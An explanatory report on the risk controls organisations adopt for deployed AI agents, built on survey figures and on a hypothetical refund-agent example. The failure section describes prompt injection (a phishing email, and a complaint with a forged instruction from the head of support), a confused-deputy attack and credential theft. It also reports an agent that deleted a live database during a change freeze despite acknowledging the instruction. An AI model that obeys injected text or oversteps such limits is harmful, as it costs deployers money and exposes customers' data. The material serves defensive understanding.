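# Risk mitigation measures organisations adopt for deployed AI agents

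## What is a deployed AI agent, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools such as email, databases or code. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, write software and process documents. Agents can also do damage in the systems they use, so organisations adopt safeguards, which are measures meant to make harm less likely or less severe. Examples include requiring a person to approve certain actions, using software to limit what the agent can reach, having staff monitor its activity, ruling out some uses, and choosing one supplier over another. Much of what the public knows about these safeguards comes from surveys in which organisations describe their own practice.

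### Agents, chatbots and fixed automation

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says most definitions include some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, is more precise and counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop. In this loop, a language model proposes the next step, the software around the model turns that proposal into a real operation such as a database query, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes another step.

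An AI agent starts from a goal, such as settling a complaint, and works out the steps itself, using whatever tools it has. A chatbot can run on the same model, but it gives text to a person, who then decides what to do with it. Fixed automation also acts on other systems, but it follows only the steps a programmer wrote in advance, such as "if the parcel is ten days late, refund the shipping fee". Because an agent chooses its own steps, it is useful for messy requests, but nobody can list beforehand everything it will do.

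According to IMDA, most company deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy. It therefore helps to ask how many of the steps the model chooses for itself, which IMDA calls autonomy, and what systems and data it can access or change, which IMDA calls action-space. The two can vary separately. For example, a software agent might be free to search every file in a company but unable to change any of them.

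A hypothetical online retailer has a customer-service agent that reads messages, looks up orders and issues 2,000 refunds a day. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent finds the order, compares the delivery date with the refund policy, sends the refund through the payment system and writes a reply. This is a familiar job for an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench, a well-known benchmark in which agents serve simulated shoppers, look up their orders and process refunds under a set of policy rules.

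Most real firms seem to be more cautious than this retailer, whose agent pays out money without supervision. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, and found that customer-facing agents mostly had narrow roles, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook.

### Developers and deployers

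The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to use, as distinct from the developer that built the model or the product. The retailer is a deployer even if its staff wrote none of the agent's code. IMDA describes a chain from model developers through platform providers, tool providers and app developers to the deployer, and then to the people who use the agent. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as when a bank builds an agent for its own staff.

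Suppliers now sell nearly ready-made agents through products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI Presence, so a company can deploy one without in-house expertise. Protection is then shared between the developer, which can train the model to resist manipulation, and the deployer. A retailer, for example, decides which databases its agent may open and which refunds need approval. IMDA still holds deployers accountable for what their agents do, and warns that an agent from an outside supplier can be difficult to observe and control.

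### How far deployment has gone

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of the 595 respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among the 1,035 respondents at smaller organisations, the figure was 22%, essentially unchanged from the year before.

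Respondents were asked to what extent their organisation was using agents in each listed business function. The questionnaire defined agents as systems that run on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), take real-world actions and are "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow".

These are shares of respondents, not companies, and each answer is one employee's account of their employer. Scaling in a single function is also a fairly easy threshold to meet. Only about two in ten respondents said that agents had reached that phase across their whole organisation, against 47% for chatbots. Still, the rise among large organisations is big enough that it probably reflects a real change. Many of them are past the trial stage, and their safeguards now have to work on live systems.

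### Four kinds of failure

An agent can simply make a mistake, such as refunding $90 instead of $9 or refunding the wrong order. In tests, the best current models rarely make errors with money. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks, and none of them made a payment or budget error.

Procedural mistakes are harder to see because the final result can still look right. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models through 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In one task, a customer disputes a bank transaction, and an agent can file the dispute correctly without giving the customer a notice that US banking rules require. Of 840 runs, 69% reached the right outcome, but only 14% both reached it and followed the required procedure.

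The 14% figure is rough. The seven models were not the strongest available by late 2026, and another AI model graded much of the procedure. That grader agreed with a human expert on 88% of the 120 runs used to develop it. But the gap is too wide for grading errors to explain. A retailer that checks only whether refund amounts are correct would miss most failures of this sort.

An agent can also competently do something that nobody wanted. IMDA calls these unauthorised actions, and includes cases where an agent skips an approval that company policy requires. The cause may be a goal worded too loosely. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they force a restart.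 The refund agent, if told to close complaints quickly, might send money to customers who had only asked where their parcel was.

A clear instruction does not prevent this either. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes how, in July 2025, an agent deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes that no software enforced, after acknowledging the instruction to leave the database alone.

Agents can also be attacked through prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a phishing email containing instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The refund agent could receive an ordinary complaint with an extra line at the bottom, supposedly from the head of support, ordering refunds on the customer's last ten purchases. This can work because the model receives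 the retailer's instructions and the customer's message as one run of text and has no reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots, though the studies it cites for this are mostly from 2024 and 2025.

Some models fall for much cruder deceit. *Agent Money Benchmark* also included 26 tasks with a dishonest counterparty. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. When a seller asked the agent to pay again for data it had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. The set of tasks is small, but the differences are large, and a deployer could not predict them from the brand name.

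The last kind of failure is misuse of the agent's credentials. An agent identifies itself to other systems with secret keys or tokens, much as an employee uses a password. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal these credentials when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Someone who steals the refund agent's token may be able to send requests straight to the payment system, and the records will show the agent's name.

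Sometimes an attacker uses an agent's access without stealing anything. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a system with many rights to act for them. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation connects an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's access. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, and from there the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, but none of its steps is unusual. The confused deputy problem also overlaps with prompt injection, since injected text is one way to get the agent to act for the attacker.

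### Why acting raises the stakes

If a chatbot misstates the refund policy, the error usually causes harm only if a person acts on it, and that person may doubt or check the answer first. An agent can act on its own error without a person making that decision. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) says that a customer-service agent produces both a conversation and "a sequence of consequential operational actions".

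The harm depends on what actions the agent can take. An agent that can only read order records might leak them, while one that can write to them might also corrupt them. IMDA asks deployers to consider whether an action is easy to undo. It is easy to undo a wrongly scheduled meeting, but not an email sent to an outsider. IMDA counts payments as irreversible. The retailer can ask a customer to send $90 back, for example, but the customer may not do so.

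An error in one step can also cause errors in later ones. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up a stock figure, causing other steps to order far too much or too little. If the refund agent wrongly concludes that a parcel is lost, the retailer may refund the customer, write off the item and open a claim against the courier.

The volume of an agent's work also makes its errors harder to catch. An agent that issues 2,000 refunds a day issues one every 43 seconds, around the clock. Spending one minute checking each refund would take more than 33 hours of staff time a day. If a fault began at six on Friday evening and nobody noticed until nine on Monday morning, it could affect about 5,000 refunds. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the general point that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent fails.

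All of this depends on what an organisation lets its agent do. If the retailer let its agent draft refunds but not send them, the stakes would be nearly as low as those of a chatbot, but the retailer would lose much of the saving in labour.

### Where the safeguards sit

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 distinct measures for reducing AI risk from 13 published frameworks and found that people use the same terms for different actions. "Control", "guardrail", "mitigation" and "safeguard" often overlap in meaning. It is easier to sort the measures by when they take effect than by name. The table does this for the refund agent, using invented limits.

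| Stage | Main safeguards | On the refund agent's path |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Choice of uses and supplier, testing, gradual rollout | The retailer allows refunds, rules out fraud disputes and starts with a few customers |
| At the moment of access | A separate identity, narrow permissions | The agent can open order records but not payroll |
| At the moment of action | Human approval, automatic checks, spending limits | A refund above $200 waits for an employee |
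| During operation | Monitoring, activity records, a way to stop the agent | Staff see refunds jump and switch the agent off |
| After a failure | Incident response, repair, new credentials | The retailer cancels the agent's keys and traces the wrong refunds |

Reid and colleagues sort safeguards by function instead. Prevention controls reduce the chance of a failure, and recovery controls detect failures and limit the harm. Both depend on foundational controls, such as identity and logging, which are needed to tell which agent did what. Assurance activities test whether the other safeguards work.

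Where a safeguard operates matters as much as its type. Suppose the $200 limit exists only in the refund agent's own software. It will block a large refund the agent issues by mistake, but not one requested by a thief who uses the agent's token to access the payment system directly. A limit enforced by the payment system would block both. Neither version would prevent a thousand mistaken refunds of $20 each.

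## Which safeguards do organisations say they use or plan?

Surveys ask whether a company limits its agents or keeps a person involved, but seldom what the limits are or what the person checks. The percentages are useful only alongside the wording of each answer, because answers that sound alike can describe very different protection.

### KPMG's quarterly survey

Every quarter, the audit and consulting firm KPMG surveys executives at American companies with annual revenue of $1 billion or more. In the first quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) asked 130 of them which risk mitigation measures their organisation was putting in place for AI agents "in the next 6 to 12 months".

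The series is therefore mainly a record of plans. Executives could choose a safeguard that was already running, one that a team was building, or one that was only in next year's budget. In that first quarter only 11% of the organisations had deployed agents, while 65% were piloting them, so most respondents were describing safeguards for agents not yet in regular use. A year later the share with deployed agents had reached 54%, according to KPMG's press release *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026). A larger share of the later answers probably describes safeguards already in use, though KPMG does not separate these from planned ones.

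KPMG has published figures for six answers, and leaders could evidently choose several, since the percentages add up to far more than 100:

- deploying agents from "trusted tech providers"
- keeping agents away from sensitive data unless a person oversees the access
- requiring human-in-the-loop oversight, because the organisation is "not yet comfortable with autonomous agents"
- having a person validate an agent's outputs without overseeing each action or decision
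- building controls into agents, along with procedures for monitoring and evaluation
- identifying high-risk uses in which an agent may not decide on its own

KPMG uses "human in the loop" in both its oversight answer and its validation answer, but these are different safeguards. With a human in the loop, an employee of the online retailer would approve each refund before the money moved. With output validation, the employee would check the refund and the reply to the customer, but not which records the agent opened along the way. KPMG doesn't specify whether that check happens before or after the customer gets the money. In the table, "human in the loop" means only that a person must approve an action before the agent takes it.

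| Quarter (leaders surveyed) | Trusted providers | Limits on sensitive data | Human in the loop | Output validation | Built-in controls | High-risk decisions barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 (100) | 23% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Q1 2025 (130) | 63% | 52% | 28% | 22% | – | – |
| Q2 2025 (not stated) | 55% | 45% | 45% | 25% | – | – |
| Q3 2025 (130) | 74% | 63% | 61% | 42% | – | – |
| Q4 2025 (130) | 72% | 60% | nearly half | – | – | – |
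| Q1 2026 (237) | 44% or 47% | – | – | 57% or 63% | 43% | 43% |
| Q2 2026 (204) | – | – | – | 52% | – | – |
| Q3 2026 (not stated) | – | – | – | – | – | 49% |

A dash marks an answer that KPMG left out of its published summary for that quarter, though respondents may still have chosen it. Several early figures come from later editions, where KPMG printed them for comparison.

Relying on trusted providers was the most common plan throughout 2025. It led even in the second quarter, when KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) put it at 55%, compared with 45% each for keeping a human in the loop and placing limits on sensitive data.

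In the September edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), all four answers were between 16 and 19 percentage points higher than in June. The four percentages add up to 170% in June and 240% in September, so the average number of these answers each leader chose rose from about 1.7 to 2.4.

The top answers changed little in the fourth quarter. In KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), 72% of leaders cited trusted providers and 60% cited limits on sensitive data. Nearly half also said they used human-in-the-loop controls, which KPMG described as applying "across high-risk workflows". That is narrower than the previous quarter's answer about oversight, so comparing the two figures does not reliably show a decline.

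In a companion survey, KPMG (2026) polled more than 100 leaders in each of three industries between 7 November and 15 December 2025. Among asset managers and private equity firms, 76% planned to use trusted providers, a share at least as high as among large companies in general.

### The change in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, output validation became the top-ranked safeguard. KPMG surveyed 237 leaders between 17 February and 17 March and published two sets of figures. Its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) gives 57% for output validation and 44% for trusted providers. The press release gives 63% and 47%, without explaining the difference.

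The 44% figure is also slightly unclear. One version of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) lists high-risk bans only together with trusted providers, at 44% for the pair. The fuller version repeats that line but also lists the bans separately, at 43%. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported 43% for the bans and 43% for built-in controls. It seems safest to say that a little under half of the leaders chose each of these three answers, and that clearly more chose output validation.

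The main finding still holds. Output validation stood at 22% a year earlier, and a rise to either 57% or 63% is far too large to be explained by chance differences in who responded. The fall in trusted providers from 72% in the previous quarter is also too large. However, these shifts may not mean that companies changed their plans, because the mix of respondents and the choices offered may also have changed.

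KPMG's later summaries do not mention limits on sensitive data or the stricter form of human oversight. KPMG may have dropped or reworded these answers. If it still offered them in early 2026, fewer than half of the leaders chose each one, since KPMG named trusted providers as the second most common answer. The published figures therefore do not show that big companies have stopped restricting their agents' access to data.

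In the June edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), output validation again ranked first, at 52%, among 204 leaders who answered between 28 April and 25 May. The drop from 57% is small enough to be due to chance. The edition shows no other agent safeguard.

In KPMG's third-quarter results, from September 2026, 49% of leaders said their organisation had defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not make decisions autonomously, slightly above the 43% in early 2026. KPMG's summary gives no sample size or ranking of safeguards, so it is unclear whether output validation still ranked first.

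### What each answer commits a company to

The popularity of trusted providers is hard to interpret because the answer does not define "trusted". In another question in the same series, in the second quarter of 2025, KPMG asked leaders what mattered most in choosing a supplier of generative AI, and 74% named data privacy and security. Two quarters earlier, when KPMG (2025) surveyed 100 leaders, the top factor was scalability and performance, at 66%. By mid-2025, then, "trusted" probably meant mainly that a supplier would protect the company's data.

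It is sensible to want a supplier with strong data protection, but that supplier can still sell an agent that sends refunds to the wrong customers. The *Agent Money Benchmark* results also showed that a good reputation is not a reliable guide to how an agent will behave.

In early 2025, 67% of leaders planned to buy only pre-built agents. By the third quarter, this had fallen to 41%, while 57% preferred to combine bought agents with ones built in-house. When a company assembles an agent itself, a trusted provider may supply little more than the model, and the company has to design the permissions and limits.

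Companies can limit access to sensitive data with a technical restriction. The retailer, for example, could give its refund agent no route to payroll. But the answer in KPMG's list only rules out access "without human oversight", and a company may decide for itself how much oversight is enough. Two firms could both choose this answer in good faith even if one requires an employee to approve each request for a customer's bank details and the other opens the whole customer database and asks a manager to look at the activity records on Fridays.

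The term "built-in controls" is even vaguer. It could cover a spending limit, a filter that removes card numbers from replies, or an instruction telling the agent to be careful. It also does not distinguish a limit in the agent's own software from a stronger one in the payment system.

A ban on autonomous decisions in high-risk cases is more definite, because someone has to write down the cases. Examples would include the retailer's decision to keep fraud disputes away from its agent, or a bank's decision that no agent may close an account. But the share of companies with such a list doesn't show how long the lists are, and a company could define "high-risk" so narrowly that the ban almost never applies.

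As for human checking, KPMG has some evidence on what makes people step in. In the second quarter of 2026, KPMG asked what triggers a decision to override an AI output:

| Trigger | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| The output conflicts with legal or regulatory requirements | 47% |
| Confidence or quality scores fall below limits | 43% |
| Overrides happen case by case, without formal criteria | 33% |
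| Business judgement differs from the AI recommendation | 29% |
| The output exceeds predefined risk thresholds | 29% |

The question covered AI outputs in general, including those from chatbots and forecasting tools. Even so, surprisingly few leaders said they used a threshold (last row). A threshold is the easiest trigger to apply consistently because nobody has to notice anything odd. For example, every refund above $200 goes to an employee. Fewer than a third of the leaders said they used one, and slightly more said that overrides had no formal criteria.

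In the same survey, 43% of leaders said human oversight skills, such as judging when to escalate a case, were among their biggest challenges in deploying agents. Only data readiness ranked higher. The safeguard that large American companies chose most often in early and mid-2026 depends on these skills.

Half of the leaders in the late-2025 survey planned to spend between $10 million and $50 million over the following year on securing agent systems, tracing data and strengthening model governance. But in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), more executives chose speed of implementation (83%) than security, compliance and auditability (75%) when asked what companies need most to deploy agents. That difference is relevant to the same executives' reported plans for approval steps, because those steps slow agents down.

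### What security staff say happens now

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association for the computer security industry, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online, from organisations of various sizes and locations. Most of the questions were about current practice. Token Security, which sells software for managing the identities and access of agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the association's analysts interpreted the results.

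Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 53% of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have a person review riskier actions. Another 24% keep a human in the loop for most tasks, and 13% report giving agents full autonomy. The published summary does not cover the remaining 10%.

The most common arrangement is thus a rule that sorts actions, like the retailer's $200 limit. This saves most of the labour, but the protection it gives depends on how well the rule separates safe actions from dangerous ones.

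Together, the 13% and the 53% suggest that about two-thirds of these organisations let agents do at least some work without prior approval. In a larger survey, reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI can act on its own. The surveys asked different questions, so their figures are not closely comparable, but in both, most organisations allow independent action.

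This does not necessarily contradict KPMG's finding, a few months earlier, that 61% of leaders would require human-in-the-loop oversight. KPMG asked executives at very large American companies about the coming year, while the Cloud Security Alliance asked technical staff at organisations of all sizes what their agents do today. An executive can also truthfully promise human oversight when it will apply to one action in fifty. The technical staff's answers are probably the better guide to what agents were allowed to do in early 2026, because respondents were describing existing systems and their answers distinguished "most tasks" from "higher-risk actions".

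### When an agent leaves its permitted scope

When asked in the same survey what happens when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% said the action requires human approval, 24% said it must be logged, and 11% said their systems block it automatically.

Suppose the refund agent tries to open a payroll file. If the system blocks the attempt, the agent can't read the file. If the system asks for approval, the agent waits while an employee decides whether the request makes sense. If the system only logs the attempt, the agent reads the file and the company has a record of it.

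Blocking and approval both hold the action back, and together they account for 49% of respondents. Another 24% log the action, which records it without stopping it. Yet 66% said they had clear guardrails defining the boundaries of their agents, so some organisations appear to have set boundaries without anything that stops an agent from crossing them. The gap between 66% and 49% may overstate how many, because the three published responses cover only 73% of respondents and the others may have chosen something as strict as blocking or approval.

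Approval can fail when a prompt injection sends an agent outside its scope, because the agent's request will look like any other and the employee who receives it has to notice that something is wrong. Automatic blocking avoids this problem but also stops the occasional legitimate exception, such as a refund that requires an unusual record. That may be why so few organisations block outright, although the association's summary does not give their reasons.

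When the association asked what should govern an agent's behaviour, respondents mostly named the risk of the action (63%) and whether a person had authorised it (53%). A system can check both at the moment an agent acts, which security specialists call runtime authorisation. This is still a goal for many respondents, and about 79% said that controls that take context into account would be important or very important over the next two years.

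### From launch to retirement

The survey also followed agents through their working lives, which KPMG's list does not. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) has these figures from the same 418 people:

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Review agents' permissions | 68% |
| Document clearly what each agent is for | 59% |
| Monitor agents mainly at intervals | 59% |
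| Have a formal process for retiring agents | 21% |
| Are highly confident that they fully retire agents | 19% |

Organisations are much better at deploying agents than at retiring them. Retiring an agent includes removing its credentials and permissions, which otherwise keep working after the organisation stops using it. If the retailer replaced its refund agent and forgot to revoke the old one's token, anyone who found the token could still request money from the payment system, and no employee would be monitoring an agent that everyone thought was gone.

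Token Security, which sponsored the survey, sells tools for finding and managing such agents, so it had a reason to want the question included. That is a good reason to be careful with the exact percentage, but a weaker reason to dismiss the large gap between 68% and 21%, which comes from respondents' answers to two questions about their own workplace.

Periodic monitoring is a modest safeguard for a fast agent. The refund agent would process about 14,000 refunds between weekly checks. These checks cost little and could still catch a slow drift in quality.

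These answers cover only the agents that respondents know about. In the past year, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one previously unknown agent, and an unregistered agent is unlikely to have had its permissions reviewed.

Reviews do not guarantee narrow access. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than necessary, and 52% said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. Inheriting access is convenient because an employee who sets up an agent under their own account need not ask anyone for new permissions, but the agent can then reach everything the employee can. Least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task needs, would require someone to decide which permissions to remove.

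### Policies and responsibility

Some organisations cite a policy or a person in charge as a safeguard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of data on AI, found that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. These policies cover fairness, privacy and other topics, and a company can have one that never mentions agents. The most common obstacle to putting responsible AI into practice was gaps in knowledge (59%), ahead of budget constraints (48%).

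In a survey of senior AI executives published in September 2026, EY (2026), another large audit and consulting firm, found that organisations were deploying autonomous systems too fast for their processes and controls to keep up. Like KPMG, EY sells services in this field, but its finding is consistent with what the security staff described.

Organisations differ on who is responsible for AI. In KPMG's Q2 2026 survey, 34% of leaders said a named senior executive was accountable for business decisions that AI informs or carries out, and 32% said the chief executive or executive committee was. Only 10% named a central committee for AI governance or risk. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked which team owns the identity and access of agents, 28% of respondents said security, 21% said development or engineering, and 19% said IT. Another 9% named the identity and access management specialists,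 who do this job for human employees.

The two sets of answers are compatible, because a chief information officer can be accountable for the refund agent while nobody in particular is in charge of its token. For safeguards that depend on routine work, such as removing old permissions, having a specific person in charge of the token probably matters more than having an accountable executive.

### What recurs and what surveys rarely ask

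The KPMG and Cloud Security Alliance lists both include some form of human checking, usually near the top, along with a distinction between ordinary and high-risk actions and some limits on what agents can access. Choice of supplier appears only in KPMG's list, where it ranked first throughout 2025. The published results from the security staff include no comparable question, so the difference doesn't show that this measure is specific to large American companies.

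Technical safeguards get much less attention. Bryan McGowan, KPMG's head of trusted AI, told the trade publication CIO Dive for its September 2025 coverage of the survey that organisations were strengthening "zero trust, immutable logging, chain-of-thought transparency and fail-safe protocols". Zero trust means verifying every request, even from inside the network. Immutable logs are records that nobody can alter afterwards, chain-of-thought transparency lets people see the model's written reasoning, and fail-safe protocols leave things in a safe state when something breaks. None of the four has its own entry among the six answers KPMG has published. A company that had invested heavily in all of them would have had to choose "built-in controls", the same answer as a company that had added a sentence to a prompt.

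KPMG's survey also doesn't list sandboxes, which confine the effects of an agent's actions, as a safeguard. It mentions them elsewhere as places where employees can practise working with agents.

Some of the monitoring that organisations report may track costs rather than what agents do. In the third quarter of 2026, KPMG found that 70% of enterprises used real-time dashboards to assess performance, but it listed these alongside measures such as cost reviews and usage budgets. The nearest equivalent in the previous quarter was dashboards for monitoring AI costs, at 66%. A dashboard of that kind would show the retailer that its agent was using too much computing power, but might not show that the agent was refunding the wrong people.

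Few surveys include questions about credentials. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey on access, a third of respondents did not know how often their organisation changes its agents' credentials. Regular changes limit how long a stolen token stays useful, so it is unclear whether these organisations have this basic protection against misuse.

Hardly any of the published questions deal with what happens after a failure: whether the company can reverse an agent's actions, how quickly it can revoke access, or whether anyone has tested the off switch. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* comes closest, reporting that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if costs went over approved limits. An emergency stop may well be faster, because switching off one faulty agent is less contentious than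 pausing AI across a company to save money. If it also took three days, the retailer's agent would issue another 6,000 refunds before it was stopped.

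## Why do surveys rank the same safeguards differently?

In 2025, large American companies told KPMG that their most common safeguard would be using a trusted provider, but in 2026 they put output validation first. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed security staff and found that about half of organisations have a person review only the riskier actions. It published nothing about providers. Some of these differences probably reflect how companies protect themselves, but much of the disagreement comes from how the surveys work, and a ranking can change without any company changing what it does.

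### Chance

If KPMG surveyed a different 130 executives on the same day, it would get slightly different percentages. The usual measure of this is the 95% margin of error. If a polling firm drew many random samples of the same size, about 95% of them would give a result within the margin of the true figure. The formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who chose an answer and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the typical size of a chance error, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin that covers 95% of cases.

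In the fourth quarter of 2025, 72% of the 130 leaders KPMG surveyed planned to use trusted providers. The 95% margin of error for that figure is about 8 percentage points either way. For the 52% of 204 leaders who chose output validation in the second quarter of 2026, it is about 7 points.

In KPMG's survey for the first quarter of 2026, 57% of the 237 respondents chose output validation, 44% chose trusted providers, and 43% each chose built-in controls and high-risk bans. One percentage point is two or three people, so the order of the last three answers is not meaningful. A gap would have to be about 9 points to be unlikely to arise by chance, assuming that leaders who chose one answer were no more or less likely to choose the other. Output validation's 13-point lead over trusted providers was therefore probably not due to chance.

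These margins are too small, however, because the formula works only for random samples. Business surveys mostly rely on people who have joined a panel or responded to an invitation, and executives who volunteer for a survey about AI may be keener on it than those who ignore the invitation. A bigger sample doesn't fix this. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) covers 2,110 leaders in 20 countries, which by the formula gives a margin of only 2 points. But KPMG's account of its method leaves out how it recruited them, so outsiders can't tell how much larger the real error is.

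Even the number of respondents can be unclear. KPMG gives a sample of 130 for the fourth quarter of 2025, but the data tables under the same press release show 305 answers. The 305 may come from KPMG's companion survey of more than 100 leaders in each of three industries. If 305 people had answered the question on safeguards, the margin of error on the 72% would be 5 percentage points instead of 8.

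### The sudden fall of trusted providers

The share of leaders choosing trusted providers fell from 72% in the last quarter of 2025 to 44% in the first quarter of 2026, or to 47% according to KPMG's press release. Either fall, 28 points or 25, is far larger than the margin of error for a change between the two samples, which is about 10 points.

The difference does not seem to come from a change in the question. KPMG's 2026 survey still asked about the next 6 to 12 months, and its answer option about "looking to deploy" agents from trusted providers is nearly identical to the one in KPMG's *Q1 2025 AI Pulse Survey* (2025).

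The published list of answers did change, with built-in controls and high-risk bans first appearing in the 2026 results. These additions would have taken votes from the older answers if leaders could pick only three, but should have made little difference if they could pick as many as they liked. KPMG's new global questionnaire used a top-three format for a question about challenges to AI strategy. The shares for that question's 11 answers add up to 301%, which, allowing for rounding, fits everyone picking three. KPMG has not published whether the safeguards question used the same format.

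The sample also changed when the American survey became part of the global study, and the number of respondents rose from 130 to 237. At the same time, the share of organisations with deployed agents rose from 26% to 54%. KPMG also found that 62% of leaders named skills gaps as a barrier to showing a return on AI, up from 25% a quarter earlier, and 65% named difficulty in scaling, up from 33%. Companies do not develop skills gaps that fast, so the new sample probably explains some of the increase.

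KPMG most likely reached a different group of leaders or presented its questions differently, since so many unrelated answers changed at once. That probably also explains why the answer about trusted providers fell, rather than a sudden loss of faith in suppliers. Leaders who already had agents running may also have had less reason to choose an answer about what they were "looking to deploy".

The earlier rise is just as suspect. KPMG pointed out that the share choosing trusted providers had more than tripled in a year, from 23% to 72%. But 40 of those 49 points came in one quarter at the start of 2025, when the share of companies deploying agents stayed at 11%. The share piloting agents did rise from 37% to 65% in that quarter, and a company choosing its first product has to think about suppliers, so part of the increase may be real. Still, purchasing policy at billion-dollar companies usually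 changes slowly, so an answer that rises 40 points in one quarter and falls 28 in another is a poor measure of it.

### Plans, current practice and opinions

Two surveys can include different questions about the same safeguard. The verb in each question determines what must be true for a respondent to truthfully answer yes.

| Wording | Example | What makes a "yes" true |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | KPMG's question about the next 6 to 12 months | An intention |
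| Use | The Cloud Security Alliance's question about how agents operate now | A working arrangement |
| Have defined | McKinsey's item on having "determined how and when" outputs need a human in the loop | A decision, even if nobody follows it |
| Consider important | The Cloud Security Alliance's question about controls that take context into account | An opinion |

Survey questions and the headlines about them often use different verbs. In its first-quarter 2026 results, KPMG listed output validation under managing agent risk "in the next 6-12 months". Its press release said that organisations "now require" it. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that businesses "planned" it, which is closest to the question. Someone who read only the press release would mistake a planned safeguard for one already in use.

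Leaving out one word can distort a ranking just as much. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), the press release for the second quarter, reports that 66% of organisations have "monitoring dashboards", which the full results call cost monitoring dashboards. The press release goes on to discuss costs, so the omission is probably innocent. But anyone collecting safeguards from it could rank monitoring, at 66%, above output validation, at 52%, without realising that the 66% refers to cost monitoring.

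Some survey questions combine what organisations already do with what they plan to do. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports results from the technology news site VentureBeat's surveys of its readers and panel members. The surveys covered whether organisations let agents change live software or systems after automated tests but no human review. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July.

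The 56% consists of 32% who already allow it and 24% who are still building. These percentages exclude organisations without autonomous agents. Among all 140 respondents, 27% already allow it. A journalist could accurately report 56%, 32% or 27% from the same answers, but only the last two describe what agents may do today.

The fall from July is also hard to interpret. The share of respondents with the final say on AI purchases rose from 44% to 53% in August, but this cannot explain the fall. These buyers were more permissive than respondents in general, so having more of them should have raised the figure, and among buyers alone it fell from 88% to 61%.

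However, Plumb also reports that use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely switch tools that quickly. The two self-selected groups of respondents differed so much in their tools that they may well have differed in their caution too. The survey is therefore weak evidence that companies in general had become stricter.

Respondents can change what they mean by a word even when the questionnaire stays the same. KPMG's figure for deployed agents fell from 42% to 26% in late 2025, which KPMG attributed partly to leaders adopting stricter definitions of an agent. If that is right, some companies stopped counting certain systems as agents without switching them off, and their answers about safeguards may also have begun to refer to different systems.

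Results also depend on how demanding the question is. The Fortune article *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a July 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, in which only 12% of 603 business and technology leaders felt that risk and governance controls for agents were fully in place. In early 2026, between 64% and 68% of leaders in each world region told KPMG that they had the capabilities and governance to manage AI risks. KPMG's question covered AI in general and came seven months later, but the word "fully" probably explains much of the difference. If the online retailer had a $200 refund limit but no way to cancel its agent's token, it could honestly tell KPMG that it had the governance to manage AI risks and still say in the Harvard survey that its controls were not fully in place.

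### How plans can mislead

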